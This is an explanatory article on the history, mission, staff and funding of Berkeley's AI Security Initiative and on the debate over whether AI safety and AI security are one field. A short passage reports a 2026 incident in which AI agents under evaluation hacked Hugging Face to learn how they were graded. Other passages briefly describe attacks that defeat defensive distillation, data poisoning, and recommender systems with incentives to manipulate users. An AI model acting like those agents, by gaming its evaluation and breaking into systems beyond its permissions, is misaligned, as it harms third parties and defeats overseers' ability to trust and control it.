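# The AI Security Initiative at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity: Founding and Mission

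## What is the AI Security Initiative, and how did it begin?

The AI Security Initiative is a research and policy programme at the University of California, Berkeley. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), part of the university's School of Information, launched it in 2019. Its researchers study how AI can cause harm and write guidance for the companies, governments and other organisations that have to manage the risk. They use "security" broadly, to cover accidents and misuse as well as attacks on AI systems. Jessica Newman, a public-policy researcher, led the initiative for most of its history, and Nada Madkour, a specialist in AI standards, now directs it.

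UC Berkeley's *Program Director, AI Security Initiative*, a job notice from early 2026, describes the initiative's work as "AI risk management in the public interest". Staff research how to anticipate, measure and evaluate the risks of AI, and turn their findings into guidance for developers, users and policymakers. They also hold workshops for experts from different sectors and sit on bodies that write AI standards, including working groups of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

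### A centre for the long term

CLTC began with money from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a private grant-maker in Menlo Park, California. In March 2014 the foundation's board approved a Cyber Initiative, a five-year, $20 million programme for policy research on internet security. Foundation president Larry Kramer explained the reasoning in a memo to the board, later adapted for the public. He wrote that governments and companies already spent vast sums on stopping hackers and thieves, but hardly anyone studied the lasting consequences of the defences they chose. Few people were trained to do so, and they seldom spoke to one another. The foundation looked for institutions that could use its money and found too few.

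The scale of the plan changed that summer, when the foundation discovered that it had to pay out more than it had budgeted, as much as $50 million by the end of December, to keep the excise tax on its earnings at one per cent. It gave $5 million to Ebola relief and asked Berkeley, MIT and Stanford for proposals for the rest. Kramer acknowledged that the foundation chose them partly because few institutions could absorb $15 million quickly and use it well. All three universities also had strong faculty in the relevant subjects, but these faculty were scattered across campus and had neither the money nor a reason to work together.

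In November 2014, the Hewlett Foundation announced grants of $15 million each to Berkeley, MIT and Stanford, which Campus Technology reported on 18 November in *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford for Cyber Security Policy Work* (2014). The universities divided the subject among themselves, with MIT working on measurement and models, and Stanford on trustworthiness and the governance of networks. Berkeley's centre would assess the range of paths that cybersecurity might take, which is where the "long-term" in its name comes from.

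CLTC opened in early 2015. Its faculty director was Steven Weber, the School of Information professor who had led the group that wrote the grant request, and its executive director was Betsy Cooper, a lawyer from the Department of Homeland Security. In *Cybersecurity Will Soon Just Be Security* (2016), a San Francisco Chronicle report carried by Government Technology, Weber said he wanted the centre to "look over the horizon" and leave current battles to others. Cooper said cybersecurity would become the "master problem of the Internet era". CLTC still has a faculty director and an executive director, who oversee separate programmes, including the AI Security Initiative.

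The centre's main method is scenario planning, which involves writing several divergent stories about the future and asking what people making decisions now would need to do in each case. In May 2015 it brought about 40 executives, academics and officials to a conference centre in Marin County to begin this work, and a year later it published five scenarios as *Cybersecurity Futures 2020*. One of them, Bubble 2.0, starts with the collapse of the big internet companies. Weber illustrated it with an imaginary memo from Mark Zuckerberg to the president of the United States, in which Facebook can save its jobs only by selling its data. The stock-market crash becomes a security problem because someone will end up with users' names, friendships and face scans.

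Weber stressed that the stories were not predictions, as Berkeley reported in *Cybersecurity report imagines threat scenarios* (2016). Royal Dutch Shell had used the same method from the 1960s to the 1990s to prepare for shocks such as the oil embargoes. Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, gave the Chronicle's reporter the usual argument for the method, which is that people who have tried to anticipate the future react faster, even if they anticipated wrongly. This is plausible, but it makes the method hard to test because a scenario that never happens does not count against it.

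Other parts of CLTC deal with the present. Since January 2016, when it awarded a first round of about $900,000, the centre has given research grants to Berkeley students and faculty. Since 2018 it has run Citizen Clinic, in which students provide free security help to non-profits, city governments and other organisations that could not otherwise defend themselves. CLTC then helped found a consortium of such clinics at other universities, and in June 2023 Google pledged more than $20 million to expand the network to 20 clinics. The centre has also continued its scenario series with *Cybersecurity Futures 2030*, which it began in 2022 and for which it held workshops in cities including Delhi, Kigali and Singapore. CLTC's annual reports for 2022 and 2023 both list the AI Security Initiative under "Helping Leaders Act on Foresight", separately from the clinics.

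### Why a cybersecurity centre took up AI

CLTC's work involved AI several years before the initiative existed. In 2016, Berkeley computer scientists Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner wrote *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* with support from five sources, including the Hewlett Foundation through CLTC. The paper studies adversarial examples, which are images altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network mislabels them.

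Other researchers had proposed a defence called defensive distillation, in which an engineer trains one network, then trains a second of the same size on the first one's confidence scores instead of on plain labels. During training the engineer raises a setting called the temperature, which makes the second network's answers very confident. In the original tests, the success rate of attacks fell from 91 per cent to 0.5 per cent as the temperature rose from 1 to 100. Carlini and Wagner showed that the defence had hidden the weakness without removing it. Most earlier attacks searched for a harmful change by following the network's gradient, a measure of how its output changes when the input changes. Distillation inflated the network's internal scores so much that the gradient rounded to zero, which left these attacks with no direction to search in. Carlini and Wagner used a search that avoided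 this problem and fooled the distilled networks every time.

This is AI security in the narrow sense of protecting a model from an attacker, and it fits easily within cybersecurity. CLTC took a wider view in four scenarios for 2025, which it wrote in 2017. The rise of AI was one of their driving trends, alongside ubiquitous sensors, quantum computing and diverging national rules for the internet. CLTC's team discussed the scenarios with experts in seven cities during 2018. CLTC's *Cybersecurity Futures 2025* (2019), the press release for the findings, was published on 7 February and criticised the security agenda of the day as too narrow for the problems ahead.

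CLTC's directors later presented the AI programme as a product of this habit of looking ahead. In their letter for the *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report*, they wrote that ChatGPT and similar tools had caught many people off guard, while CLTC "has been anticipating such technologies for years". The 2016 grant and the 2017 scenarios partly support this claim. They show that the centre was treating AI as a security matter by then, but not that it foresaw ChatGPT.

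The Hewlett grant and the AI work are more closely linked by the argument used to justify both. Kramer defended the 2014 grants by arguing that choices about internet governance, in the words of the Hewlett Foundation announcement, "have profound implications for the future" and so should rest on some view of what lies ahead. CLTC's 2020 annual report introduces the initiative with nearly the same claim about AI, that today's decisions "will have profound implications for decades to come". In an interview for VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice* (2020), Newman said she expected the first attempts to put AI principles into practice to have outsized influence because of lock-in, the tendency of early procedures, technologies and regulations to persist once organisations have built on them. If she was right, research that begins only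 once the harm is plain will come after the important choices have been made.

### The launch in 2019

The AI Security Initiative launched in 2019, according to the university's 2026 recruitment notice. In their letter in the 2023 annual report, the directors place the launch "five years ago", which also means 2019 because they were writing in early 2024. Elsewhere in the report, they look back on a January presentation in Davos and invite readers to a summit the following June. CLTC counts its own age sometimes from the grant of November 2014 and sometimes from 2015.

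There is little record of the launch beyond its year. CLTC's annual reports for 2020, 2022 and 2023 do not include the month, the starting budget, or the name of a founder or founding donor. The February 2019 press release ends with a paragraph about CLTC that does not mention the initiative, which may have launched later that year. But the same paragraph also leaves out Citizen Clinic, which was already running, so the omission is weak evidence of a later launch.

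The 2020 annual report describes the initiative in more detail. By then it had published two reports, one by Newman and one by a graduate student, Will Hunt, and had started a year-long project with the California Department of Technology. Newman led the initiative as a Research Fellow. When VentureBeat covered her report in May 2020, the article credited CLTC and did not mention the initiative.

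Two undated profiles of Jessica Cussins Newman suggest how the initiative began. *Jessica Cussins Newman*, on the site of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes her as a CLTC research fellow working on "digital governance and the security implications of artificial intelligence". The OECD's profile, *Jessica Cussins*, has nearly the same text but says she leads the initiative, which it describes as a place where several disciplines study AI's effects on global security. Most likely, CLTC gave a name to research one of its fellows was already doing, and the programme grew from there, though no founding document confirms this.

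The initiative's early topics were also closer to international security than its present language of risk management suggests. An undated entry in Digital Watch's *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity*, apparently from the first year or so, describes the initiative as studying how weaknesses in AI systems could affect global security. It lists automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and new forms of warfare as examples.

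Newman came to AI from biotechnology and the social sciences. She earned a bachelor's degree in anthropology at Berkeley and a master's in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, where she wrote her thesis on big data and predictive health. Her biography at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also lists research posts at the Center for Genetics and Society, the Institute for the Future and Harvard's programme on science, technology and society. In 2016–17 she was a student fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, which works on international security.

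From there she became an AI policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, and a research adviser to The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. She kept both positions when she took charge at Berkeley. The OECD profile lists all three together, and a membership list that CNAS (2021) published that August still gives the Future of Life Institute as her affiliation. She therefore probably did not work on the initiative full-time in its first years. Her training also helps to explain why the initiative's first reports examined how companies, governments and industries make decisions about AI, rather than how to break a model, which Carlini and Wagner had studied.

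### A larger neighbour at Georgetown

In January 2019, Georgetown University established the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that covers much of the same ground. Nick Anderson (2019) reported in the Washington Post article *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* that the money came from the Open Philanthropy Project, whose main funders were the Silicon Valley entrepreneur Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The starting grant was $55 million, according to Webiography's 2024 repost of the article, almost four times what Hewlett had given to found CLTC. CSET's director, Jason Matheny, had previously run the US intelligence community's research agency. He saw "huge demand for policy analysis but very little supply", much as Kramer had five years earlier.

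Hewlett soon supported CSET as well. On 21 November 2019, CSET (2019) announced a $2 million grant from the foundation for CyberAI, a project on cybersecurity and AI led by Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown academic. According to CSET's *Hewlett Foundation Grant to Support Cutting-Edge Research*, the project would study how automation affects the speed and power of cyberattacks, how far it could improve defence, and whether it raises the risk of accidents and of escalation between states. Buchanan also planned to study the security of AI systems themselves, including adversarial learning, the field of Carlini and Wagner's attacks.

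CyberAI and the Berkeley initiative overlapped considerably, since both planned to work on automated cyberattacks and the weaknesses of AI systems. CyberAI had a narrower focus and a core of fellows and staff, while the initiative covered more topics with fewer people. CLTC thanked Hewlett among its supporters for 2020, but did not connect the money to the initiative or name a grant comparable to CyberAI's. The two programmes also began with different audiences. CSET set out to serve national policymakers in Washington, while the initiative's first large government project, shared with Berkeley's CITRIS Policy Lab, examined AI tools in California state agencies, including the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Department of Fish and Wildlife.

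## What does the initiative mean by "AI security"?

In the narrow sense, AI security means protecting AI systems from attackers, as in Carlini and Wagner's work. *Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) covers a system's data and computing pipelines as well as its models. A typical problem is data poisoning, in which an attacker slips altered examples into a model's training data so that the model makes errors that suit the attacker. Tallam is affiliated with Berkeley's computer science department, so researchers on the initiative's own campus use the phrase in this sense.

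The AI Security Initiative uses "AI security" broadly, to mean protecting people and societies from harm through AI, whatever the cause. One example is GPT-2, a language model that Jessica Newman wrote about in 2020. Its developer, OpenAI, feared that people would use it to automate phishing messages and produce misleading news articles. The model would be working as designed, so keeping attackers away from its code and data would not protect the people who could be harmed by reading its output.

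### What the broad sense covers

The broad sense of "AI security" includes safety, misuse, accidents and competition between states. This list is an interpretation of several of the initiative's texts, which support some items more firmly than others.

Misuse is the most clearly supported meaning, because the early Digital Watch entry gives cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns as examples, and people carry these out deliberately. The entry's third example, warfare, adds conflict between states.

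Newman explained the danger of competition more fully in a May 2020 interview for Global Government Forum's *OECD AI policy unit can help bolster national standards, report finds*. She warned against "AI nationalism", in which each country goes its own way on AI. She said fierce competition could encourage some countries to "cut corners on issues like safety and accountability", and the resulting distrust could help turn AI into a weapon. In this account, rivalry is less a separate kind of harm than a cause of accidents and misuse. Will Hunt studied the same pressure among companies in his report for the initiative, interviewing experts to find out whether aviation and other industries were in a "race to the bottom" as they adopted AI.

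Hunt's report has "AI safety" in its subtitle, and the initiative's 2022 mission statement also names safety. Accidents have to be inferred, at least in the early texts. Newman came close to the subject in *Pandemic is showing us we need safe and ethical AI*, a 2020 op-ed in The Hill. She described how automated systems trained on ordinary human behaviour faltered when the pandemic changed that behaviour, and how even a fairly accurate diagnostic tool could lead hospitals to test too many people. Such harm is accidental. Accidents are also what most people mean by a failure of safety, so these two parts of the list largely overlap.

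A 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, divides the subject differently, into digital, physical and political security. Digital security mainly concerns cyberattacks. Attackers have usually had to choose between reaching many people and tailoring the attack to each victim, as in spear phishing, where a fraudster studies a target before writing to them. AI can automate the tailoring, which weakens this trade-off. The report also predicts new kinds of attack, such as imitating a person's voice or poisoning another AI system's training data. Physical security covers attacks with drones and other machines, according to the Future of Life Institute's *How to Prepare for Malicious AI* (2018), a summary of the report. Political security includes surveillance, targeted propaganda and deceptive videos. The three domains overlap considerably, according to the summary.

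The initiative's early examples fit this scheme well. Automated cyberattacks are digital, disinformation is political and new forms of warfare are largely physical. The initiative may have started from a similar view of the problem, though the Digital Watch entry does not cite the report. AI security in the narrow sense, meaning attacks on AI systems, is only one item under digital security. Every threat in the 2018 report involves someone who intends harm, so the scheme leaves out accidents. The initiative's concern with unintended harm goes beyond it.

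Newman's 2019 report, *Toward AI Security*, connected the two senses. According to Digital Watch, it examined the robustness and resilience of AI systems from a cybersecurity standpoint, which is a narrow concern, and introduced a framework for navigating AI security. It then analysed ten countries' AI strategies and policies and identified gaps in them and opportunities for the countries to work together.

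### An early application: *Decision Points in AI Governance*

Newman's next report for the initiative, *Decision Points in AI Governance* (May 2020), divided the recent history of AI governance into three stages. A law blog reproduced its summary and introduction in *Operationalising AI ethics* (2020). From 2016, companies, governments and civil-society groups published principles and strategies for AI, at least 84 by September 2019. From 2018, researchers compared these documents and found growing agreement on themes such as privacy, fairness and human control. The third stage, putting the principles into practice, had largely begun in 2019, with much less agreement about how to do it. Newman catalogued 35 attempts and studied three in depth.

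Microsoft's AETHER committee brings employees from across the company into seven working groups that advise its leaders on AI. Any employee can raise a concern through an internal phone line called "Ask AETHER". Newman wrote in The Hill that the committee's discussions helped inform Microsoft's decision to refuse a California sheriff's department that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. She wrote that the committee launched in 2018, but *Aether Committee*, a page on Eric Horvitz's website, says that Horvitz and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, founded it in 2016.

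Newman concluded that such a committee needs support from both executives and employees, as well as working groups that draw on several disciplines. VentureBeat reported that she also thought AETHER showed the need for ethical leadership from the top. AETHER's influence on Microsoft's largest decisions was less clear. Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, a digest for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, pointed to the $10 billion cloud-computing contract that Microsoft won from the US Department of Defense in 2019. AETHER apparently raised a policy concern at an executive retreat that year, but never published an objection. Wright thought the committee's real effect was not yet known.

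The GPT-2 case concerns misuse. OpenAI released the model in stages over nine months of 2019, publishing larger and larger versions and studying between releases how people might abuse them. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt or a betrayal of peer review. Newman thought OpenAI deserved credit for encouraging developers to consider the consequences of a release, which was not yet normal in the field. She also saw lessons in how the company documented possible threats and kept in touch with users.

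Staged release also had drawbacks, as Wright explains. Independent researchers cannot properly evaluate a model without full access to it, and a delay holds back good uses along with bad ones. After the full release, a doctor at Imperial College London took only 24 hours to adapt GPT-2 to write scientific abstracts, work that could have happened much sooner.

Newman's third case concerns the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich democracies. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted its AI Principles, which consist of five principles and five recommendations. The G20 then endorsed identical principles, an endorsement that VentureBeat says would not have happened without Japan's leadership. In February 2020 the OECD opened an AI Policy Observatory to help governments apply the principles, with practical guidance and a live database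 of national policies.

Newman presented the Observatory as a possible counterweight to AI nationalism. She attributed the OECD's progress to expert groups from different sectors, heavy investment in outreach, and years of advocacy by several governments. She expected countries with different political and economic systems to apply the same principles differently. She told Global Government Forum that she hoped international law would eventually prohibit unacceptable uses of AI. The initiative later addressed a related question in its work on intolerable risk thresholds, which are limits set in advance on the risk a model may pose.

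The report shows how broadly the initiative uses "security". Its discussion of AETHER is mainly about safety and rights, that of GPT-2 about misuse, and that of the OECD about cooperation between states. It hardly covers attackers who break into models. Many people would call this subject AI ethics or AI governance, and the report's title uses the latter term. Newman relied partly on interviews with leaders at the organisations she was studying. They could tell her things outsiders did not know, including the structure of AETHER's working groups, but they also had reason to describe their efforts favourably, which weakens the report's evidence.

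### Three descriptions of the mission

The initiative has described its purpose in at least three ways. The early description on Digital Watch refers to research on the "global security impacts" of AI. According to CLTC's annual report for 2022, the initiative works to ensure that "strong standards for safety, fairness, and ethics" guide AI technologies. UC Berkeley's 2026 job notice describes the aim as risk management in the public interest.

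The 2022 wording adds fairness and mentions security only in the initiative's name. The initiative's work that year matched this wording and did not address warfare. Newman, her colleague Tony Barrett and others advised the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. They pressed for attention to human rights, bias and inequality. They also began work on a document, known as a profile, to adapt this kind of framework to general-purpose AI such as large language models. Ifejesu Ogunleye, who did her research at the initiative as a graduate student, published recommendations on how people harmed by AI could obtain redress.

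Security reappears in the 2026 notice, but apparently with a different meaning. The notice describes a world in which AI is "verifiably safe, secure, and accountable" to the people it affects. In the initiative's broad sense, "secure" would already include "safe", so listing both makes more sense if "secure" means protected from attack. The programme's name thus seems to keep the broad sense, while its vision statement uses something closer to the narrow one.

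Some evidence suggests that only the description changed. The older language continued alongside the new. A speaker biography in CITRIS Policy Lab's *Tech Policy Summit Speaker Headshots Bios* (2024) still described Newman's programme as studying the "global security implications" of AI. This is weak evidence, because people often reuse biographies for years, but the 2026 notice also required candidates to have expert knowledge of AI's global security implications. The interest in how organisations manage AI also predates the 2022 wording. *Decision Points* and the initiative's project with California state agencies were already about that subject.

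The kind of work did change, though. In 2020 Newman was analysing other people's attempts to put principles into practice. Two years later she and her colleagues were helping to shape a national framework and writing their own guidance. Conflict between states, prominent in the early description, had meanwhile become less central. The initiative seems to have kept its broad subject while changing its emphasis and what it produced. That shift had started by 2020, before the new wording appeared.

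### The dispute over joining safety and security

Critics argue that broad definitions blur problems that need different expertise. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) make this case in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, though they don't discuss the initiative. They divide the field by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks.

They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line might corrupt it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that something went wrong. But a checksum won't expose Eve, an eavesdropper who can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key, which only she and Bob know. Bob receives the wrong message in both cases,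 but a defence against accidents doesn't protect him from an opponent who can work around it.

Lin and colleagues believe the same holds for AI. Safety researchers work on problems such as aligning a system with human values and making it reliable in unfamiliar conditions, while security researchers model adversaries and use tools such as encryption and access control. A medical system can be well protected against data theft and still harm patients because it is biased, and a self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic and still be open to remote hacking. Funders and regulators who treat safety and security as one problem may choose the wrong remedy.

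The usual reply is that a single failure can involve both safety and security, and Lin and colleagues give examples. A hacker who takes over a self-driving car can make it crash, which turns a security breach into a safety failure. A safety flaw can also become a security problem, as when a propagandist exploits a bias that a model's developers never intended. Fixing one kind of problem can worsen the other, and a team that considers only one may not notice. Developers who make a system more transparent so that others can check its safety may also reveal its weak points to attackers, and training a model to withstand attacks can make it less accurate in ordinary use.

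These examples are good reasons to study safety and security together, but weaker reasons to use one word for both. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi and colleagues (2024) argue that risk management must include both, whatever definitions people prefer, but they keep the two sets of objectives distinct. They also define the terms differently, with safety typically meaning preventing a system from harming the world around it and security meaning protecting the system itself.

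The two ways of separating security from safety classify misuse differently. Suppose a fraudster uses an ordinary chatbot, without tampering with it, to write phishing emails. This is a security problem if the distinction depends on intent, because the fraudster means harm, but a safety problem if it depends on what needs protection, because the chatbot is intact and the victims are outside it. Misuse was central to the initiative's early work, and a broad definition at least ensures that safety and security specialists don't both overlook it.

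The dispute became more urgent in 2026, when hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, safety researchers largely saw a crisis of alignment, meaning that the agents were pursuing the wrong goals, while cybersecurity practitioners largely saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. In October, Booth (2026) reported in TIME's *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* that the two groups were clashing over how to control AI and who should decide whether it is safe.

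Kapoor and Narayanan think that both are partly right. They agree with the security practitioners that the incident was mainly a security failure, which known methods of controlling agents would have prevented. But they do not think older security practice will be enough as agents become more capable, and they call for more research on control. The incident is also hard to classify by intent, because it was a break-in for Hugging Face but an accident for OpenAI, where nobody had told the agents to attack. This supports the initiative's decision to cover both kinds of failure in one programme, though investigating such an incident still takes people with both kinds of training.

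Part of the friction is over what "AI security" means. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* (2026), written by a security specialist, complains that people now often use the term for something other than defending models against manipulation, which is what earlier researchers meant by it. Governments have added to the confusion. After Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI institute, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* dismissed the debate over names as a waste of time, but warned that attending only to misuse would be like worrying about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

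The initiative's current language of risk management may avoid some of this trouble. In *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, a consultant who has worked with both safety researchers and cybersecurity staff recalls that the researchers talked about alignment and control, while the cybersecurity staff talked about compliance, threat models and risk registers. Most organisations had little interest in highly capable AI or long-term dangers, but they would pay for help with privacy, regulation and their reputations. The consultant found that these were often the same underlying problems in another form.

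## Who runs the initiative, and who pays for it?

A programme director runs the AI Security Initiative, under the two leaders of the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC). CLTC's 2023 annual report lists them as Ann Cleaveland, the executive director, and Marti Hearst, interim dean of the School of Information, who was about to become faculty director. The initiative's director sets the research agenda, manages the researchers and the budget, and raises money for the programme.

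### The director's job

UC Berkeley's 2026 job notice allots a quarter of the director's time to running the programme, including its budget and the work it has promised to grant-makers. Another quarter is for the director's own research into AI security and risk-management standards, and a fifth is for fundraising. The remaining 30 per cent is split equally among supervising researchers, working with standards and governance bodies, and organising or speaking at events.

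One person at the initiative writes reports, checks everyone else's and looks for money to pay for them, jobs that a large institute would normally give to several people. This person spends twice as much time on fundraising as on supervision. CLTC's executive director and development staff help with the fundraising. Even so, the university required candidates for the job to have "highly skilled fundraising experience", but only preferred that they know about the initiative.

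The university expected to pay the director between $130,000 and $170,000 a year. Open Philanthropy, a frequent funder of AI safety work, has given CLTC at most $200,000 in a single grant for AI risk management. That would cover the director's salary for less than two years and leave nothing for other researchers. The post is permanent, so the director has to keep finding new grants as old ones run out.

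The university planned to start reviewing applications on 17 March 2026 and to keep the post open until it was filled. By 6 August, Madkour's online profile gave the title of director, though other websites were slower to update, and CNAS still listed Newman as director that day. The change probably happened in the spring or summer of 2026, but no more exact date is available.

Madkour has a doctorate in cybersecurity and specialises in AI standards, documentation and risk-management frameworks. An earlier profile describes Madkour as a non-resident research fellow and senior standards researcher at the initiative. Newman trained in anthropology and public policy, so the initiative's director now has a more technical background. But Madkour had already co-written guidance with Newman, which makes a sharp change of direction unlikely.

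### Visiting scholars, fellows and students

Barrett, Newman and colleagues published version 1.1 of their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which covers general-purpose AI models, in January 2025. Six of its eight authors listed the initiative as their affiliation: Newman, Anthony Barrett, Nada Madkour, Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and Evan Murphy. At least four of the six have been visiting or non-resident researchers, which suggests that the initiative relies heavily on specialists who work elsewhere.

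Barrett is a visiting scholar, a title universities usually give to researchers who join a project while keeping a post elsewhere. He works from Washington and, according to Tech Policy Press's profile of him, concentrates on AI standards and on events with "very high or catastrophic consequences". His forum profile, *Tony Barrett*, lists him as a co-founder of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. In the slides for a talk, *Future Proof?*, Barrett (2023) listed a second job as senior policy analyst at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), alongside his Berkeley title.

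Despite its name, BERI is a separate organisation. It provides services and support to university research groups to reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2022). Apart from a small core staff, its employees and contractors work inside the groups it supports, its deputy director writes in *BERI is Hiring* (2024). Late in 2022, BERI advertised for part-time assistants to help with work planned by Barrett and his Berkeley colleagues. The notice, *AI Standards Development Research Assistant* (2022), offered $30 to $50 an hour for remote work supervised by Barrett. BERI was therefore prepared to pay for work on a shared project without sending the money through the university.

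Non-resident fellows do research for the initiative without working on campus. Murphy, who has held this title, is a former Google software engineer and sits on the board of AI Governance & Safety Canada, according to Tech Policy Press. Jackson was also a non-resident fellow and worked on modelling risks and setting thresholds. Before that, Jackson evaluated AI for critical infrastructure at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and worked for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers. By July 2026 Jackson had left to direct work on AI security at the Institute for Security and Technology, according to its staff page, *Krystal Jackson*.

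Raman leads the work on thresholds and "red lines" for intolerable risks. According to Tech Policy Press, she previously worked on AI ethics and data governance for the Indian government and on participatory evaluations of AI at MIT.

The director recruits and supervises Berkeley students as graduate researchers. Ifejesu Ogunleye, for example, researched the paper on redress while she was a master's student in development practice. The initiative also takes on summer researchers, such as Nyah Mattison, who in 2023 worked jointly with another Berkeley group that studies algorithmic fairness and organised a panel on responsible AI licensing.

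### The AI Policy Hub

The initiative has trained more students through the AI Policy Hub, a fellowship programme it ran with the CITRIS Policy Lab. The lab studies technology and society and belongs to CITRIS, a University of California research centre. The partners launched the Hub in March 2022, according to CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort*. Newman co-directed the Hub with Brandie Nonnecke, then the lab's director. Fellows spent an academic year on a research project, received advice from faculty and introductions to policymakers, and presented their results at a spring symposium.

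The first six fellows came mainly from computer science, statistics and the School of Information. Angela Jin looked for ways to help defence lawyers test the statistical software that produces evidence in criminal cases. Micah Carroll studied recommender systems, which choose what people see online. A system built to maximise long-term engagement can have an incentive to manipulate its users, because changing what people want may keep them coming back. Zhouyan Liu researched China's technology policy and digital surveillance.

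CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub welcomes second cohort of graduate fellows* lists six more fellows for 2023–24. Their projects included preventing deception by language models and developing proofs that would let the public verify an AI system's fairness. CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub welcomes new class of fellows* announced a third group for 2024–25. In that group, Jaiden Fairoze worked on cryptographic methods for checking where an AI system came from, Audrey Mitchell, a law student, examined safeguards for using AI in legal proceedings, and Ezinne Nwankwo wrote guidance on data-driven tools in social services.

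The Future of Life Institute supported the Hub from its launch. It recommended a $600,000 grant to Berkeley for the programme, according to its *University of California at Berkeley* (2023). That is about $33,000 for each of the 18 fellows, though the grant may not have covered all three years and other funders may have contributed.

The fellowship has probably ended. In March 2026 CITRIS posted a retrospective, *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*, that describes the programme in the past tense and gives totals of three cohorts, 18 fellows and 11 faculty advisers. The third cohort presented its work on 22 April 2025. The CITRIS Policy Lab's web page for the Hub, *AI Policy Hub*, still uses the present tense but lists no fellows after that cohort. Neither partner seems to have announced a closure.

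### Grants for work on standards

Open Philanthropy has paid for the initiative's work on standards through small grants to CLTC, each paired with a larger one to BERI. In July 2021, it gave CLTC $25,000 for the initiative's work on developing and implementing AI standards, and gave BERI $300,000 for related work. A second pair of grants in April 2022 had the same purposes. In 2024, Open Philanthropy gave CLTC $200,000 for risk-management frameworks and the analysis of standards. The grant description does not name the initiative but closely matches its work. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2024) dates the accompanying BERI grant to February 2024.

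| Year | To CLTC | To BERI, for related work |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | $25,000 | $300,000 |
| 2022 | $20,000 | $210,000 |
| 2024 | $200,000 | $713,000 |
| Total | $245,000 | $1,223,000 |

BERI received about five times as much from Open Philanthropy as CLTC did. BERI is a separate organisation, so its grants are not income for the initiative. The grant descriptions do not specify how much of BERI's "related work" fed into the initiative's publications, but Barrett's two jobs suggest that some of it did. Open Philanthropy has therefore probably spent more on this research than it granted to CLTC.

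Other grants appear only in the acknowledgments of particular papers. Barrett and colleagues say their risk-management profile was funded by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term survival. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges the Foundational Research Grants programme at CSET, the Georgetown think tank. CSET is not a fully independent source of support, because Open Philanthropy also paid for its launch.

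CLTC has a wider range of donors than this. In its 2022 report, it thanked the Omidyar Network, the energy company Repsol and Okta for Good, among others. Google, Fortinet and Meta joined the list in 2023, and Hewlett, the founding donor, added to the centre's reserves that year. The reports do not show how much of this money reached the initiative, so its total budget and the share from funders concerned with catastrophic risk remain unclear.

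### A neutral place to meet?

UC Berkeley's notice calls the initiative a "neutral convening platform" for experts from different sectors. Its known funders make this claim worth examining. Open Philanthropy classed all six grants in the table under potential risks from advanced AI, and said BERI's 2022 grant was meant to promote safety standards that might reduce those risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute have similar concerns. Critics think this outlook draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination. Funders can influence a programme by paying for some subjects and not others, even if they don't dictate its conclusions.

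Some of the initiative's people also have ties to these organisations. Barrett works for BERI and helped found an institute focused on global catastrophes. The OECD's profile *Jessica Cussins* records that, while leading the initiative, Newman held a post at the Future of Life Institute, which supported the Hub. There is no evidence that her position influenced the grant, but a neutral host would want to disclose such a connection.

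The Hub is good evidence that the money did not narrow the research. Its fellows used a programme backed by the Future of Life Institute to study criminal evidence, privacy and social services, which have little to do with human extinction. The initiative's guidance is also broad. Barrett's 2023 slides list bias, privacy and fundamental rights alongside the loss of control over an AI system, and report comments on the draft profile from more than 70 people. The guidance is weaker evidence, because a funder worried about catastrophe could accept the other topics as long as its own received enough attention.

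Outside experts helped change the initiative's position in the thresholds paper. A November 2024 draft defined intolerable risks by the dangerous capabilities that malicious users might exploit. The researchers held a roundtable in Berkeley that month and an online workshop in December, with participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. They then extended the definition to harms that build up gradually, including large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. They credit both the workshops and recent policy developments for the change. In the final version, Raman and colleagues warn that concentrating on the misuse of advanced capabilities could come at the expense of "tackling current AI hazards". The change would be surprising if funders had been steering the paper towards catastrophic risk.

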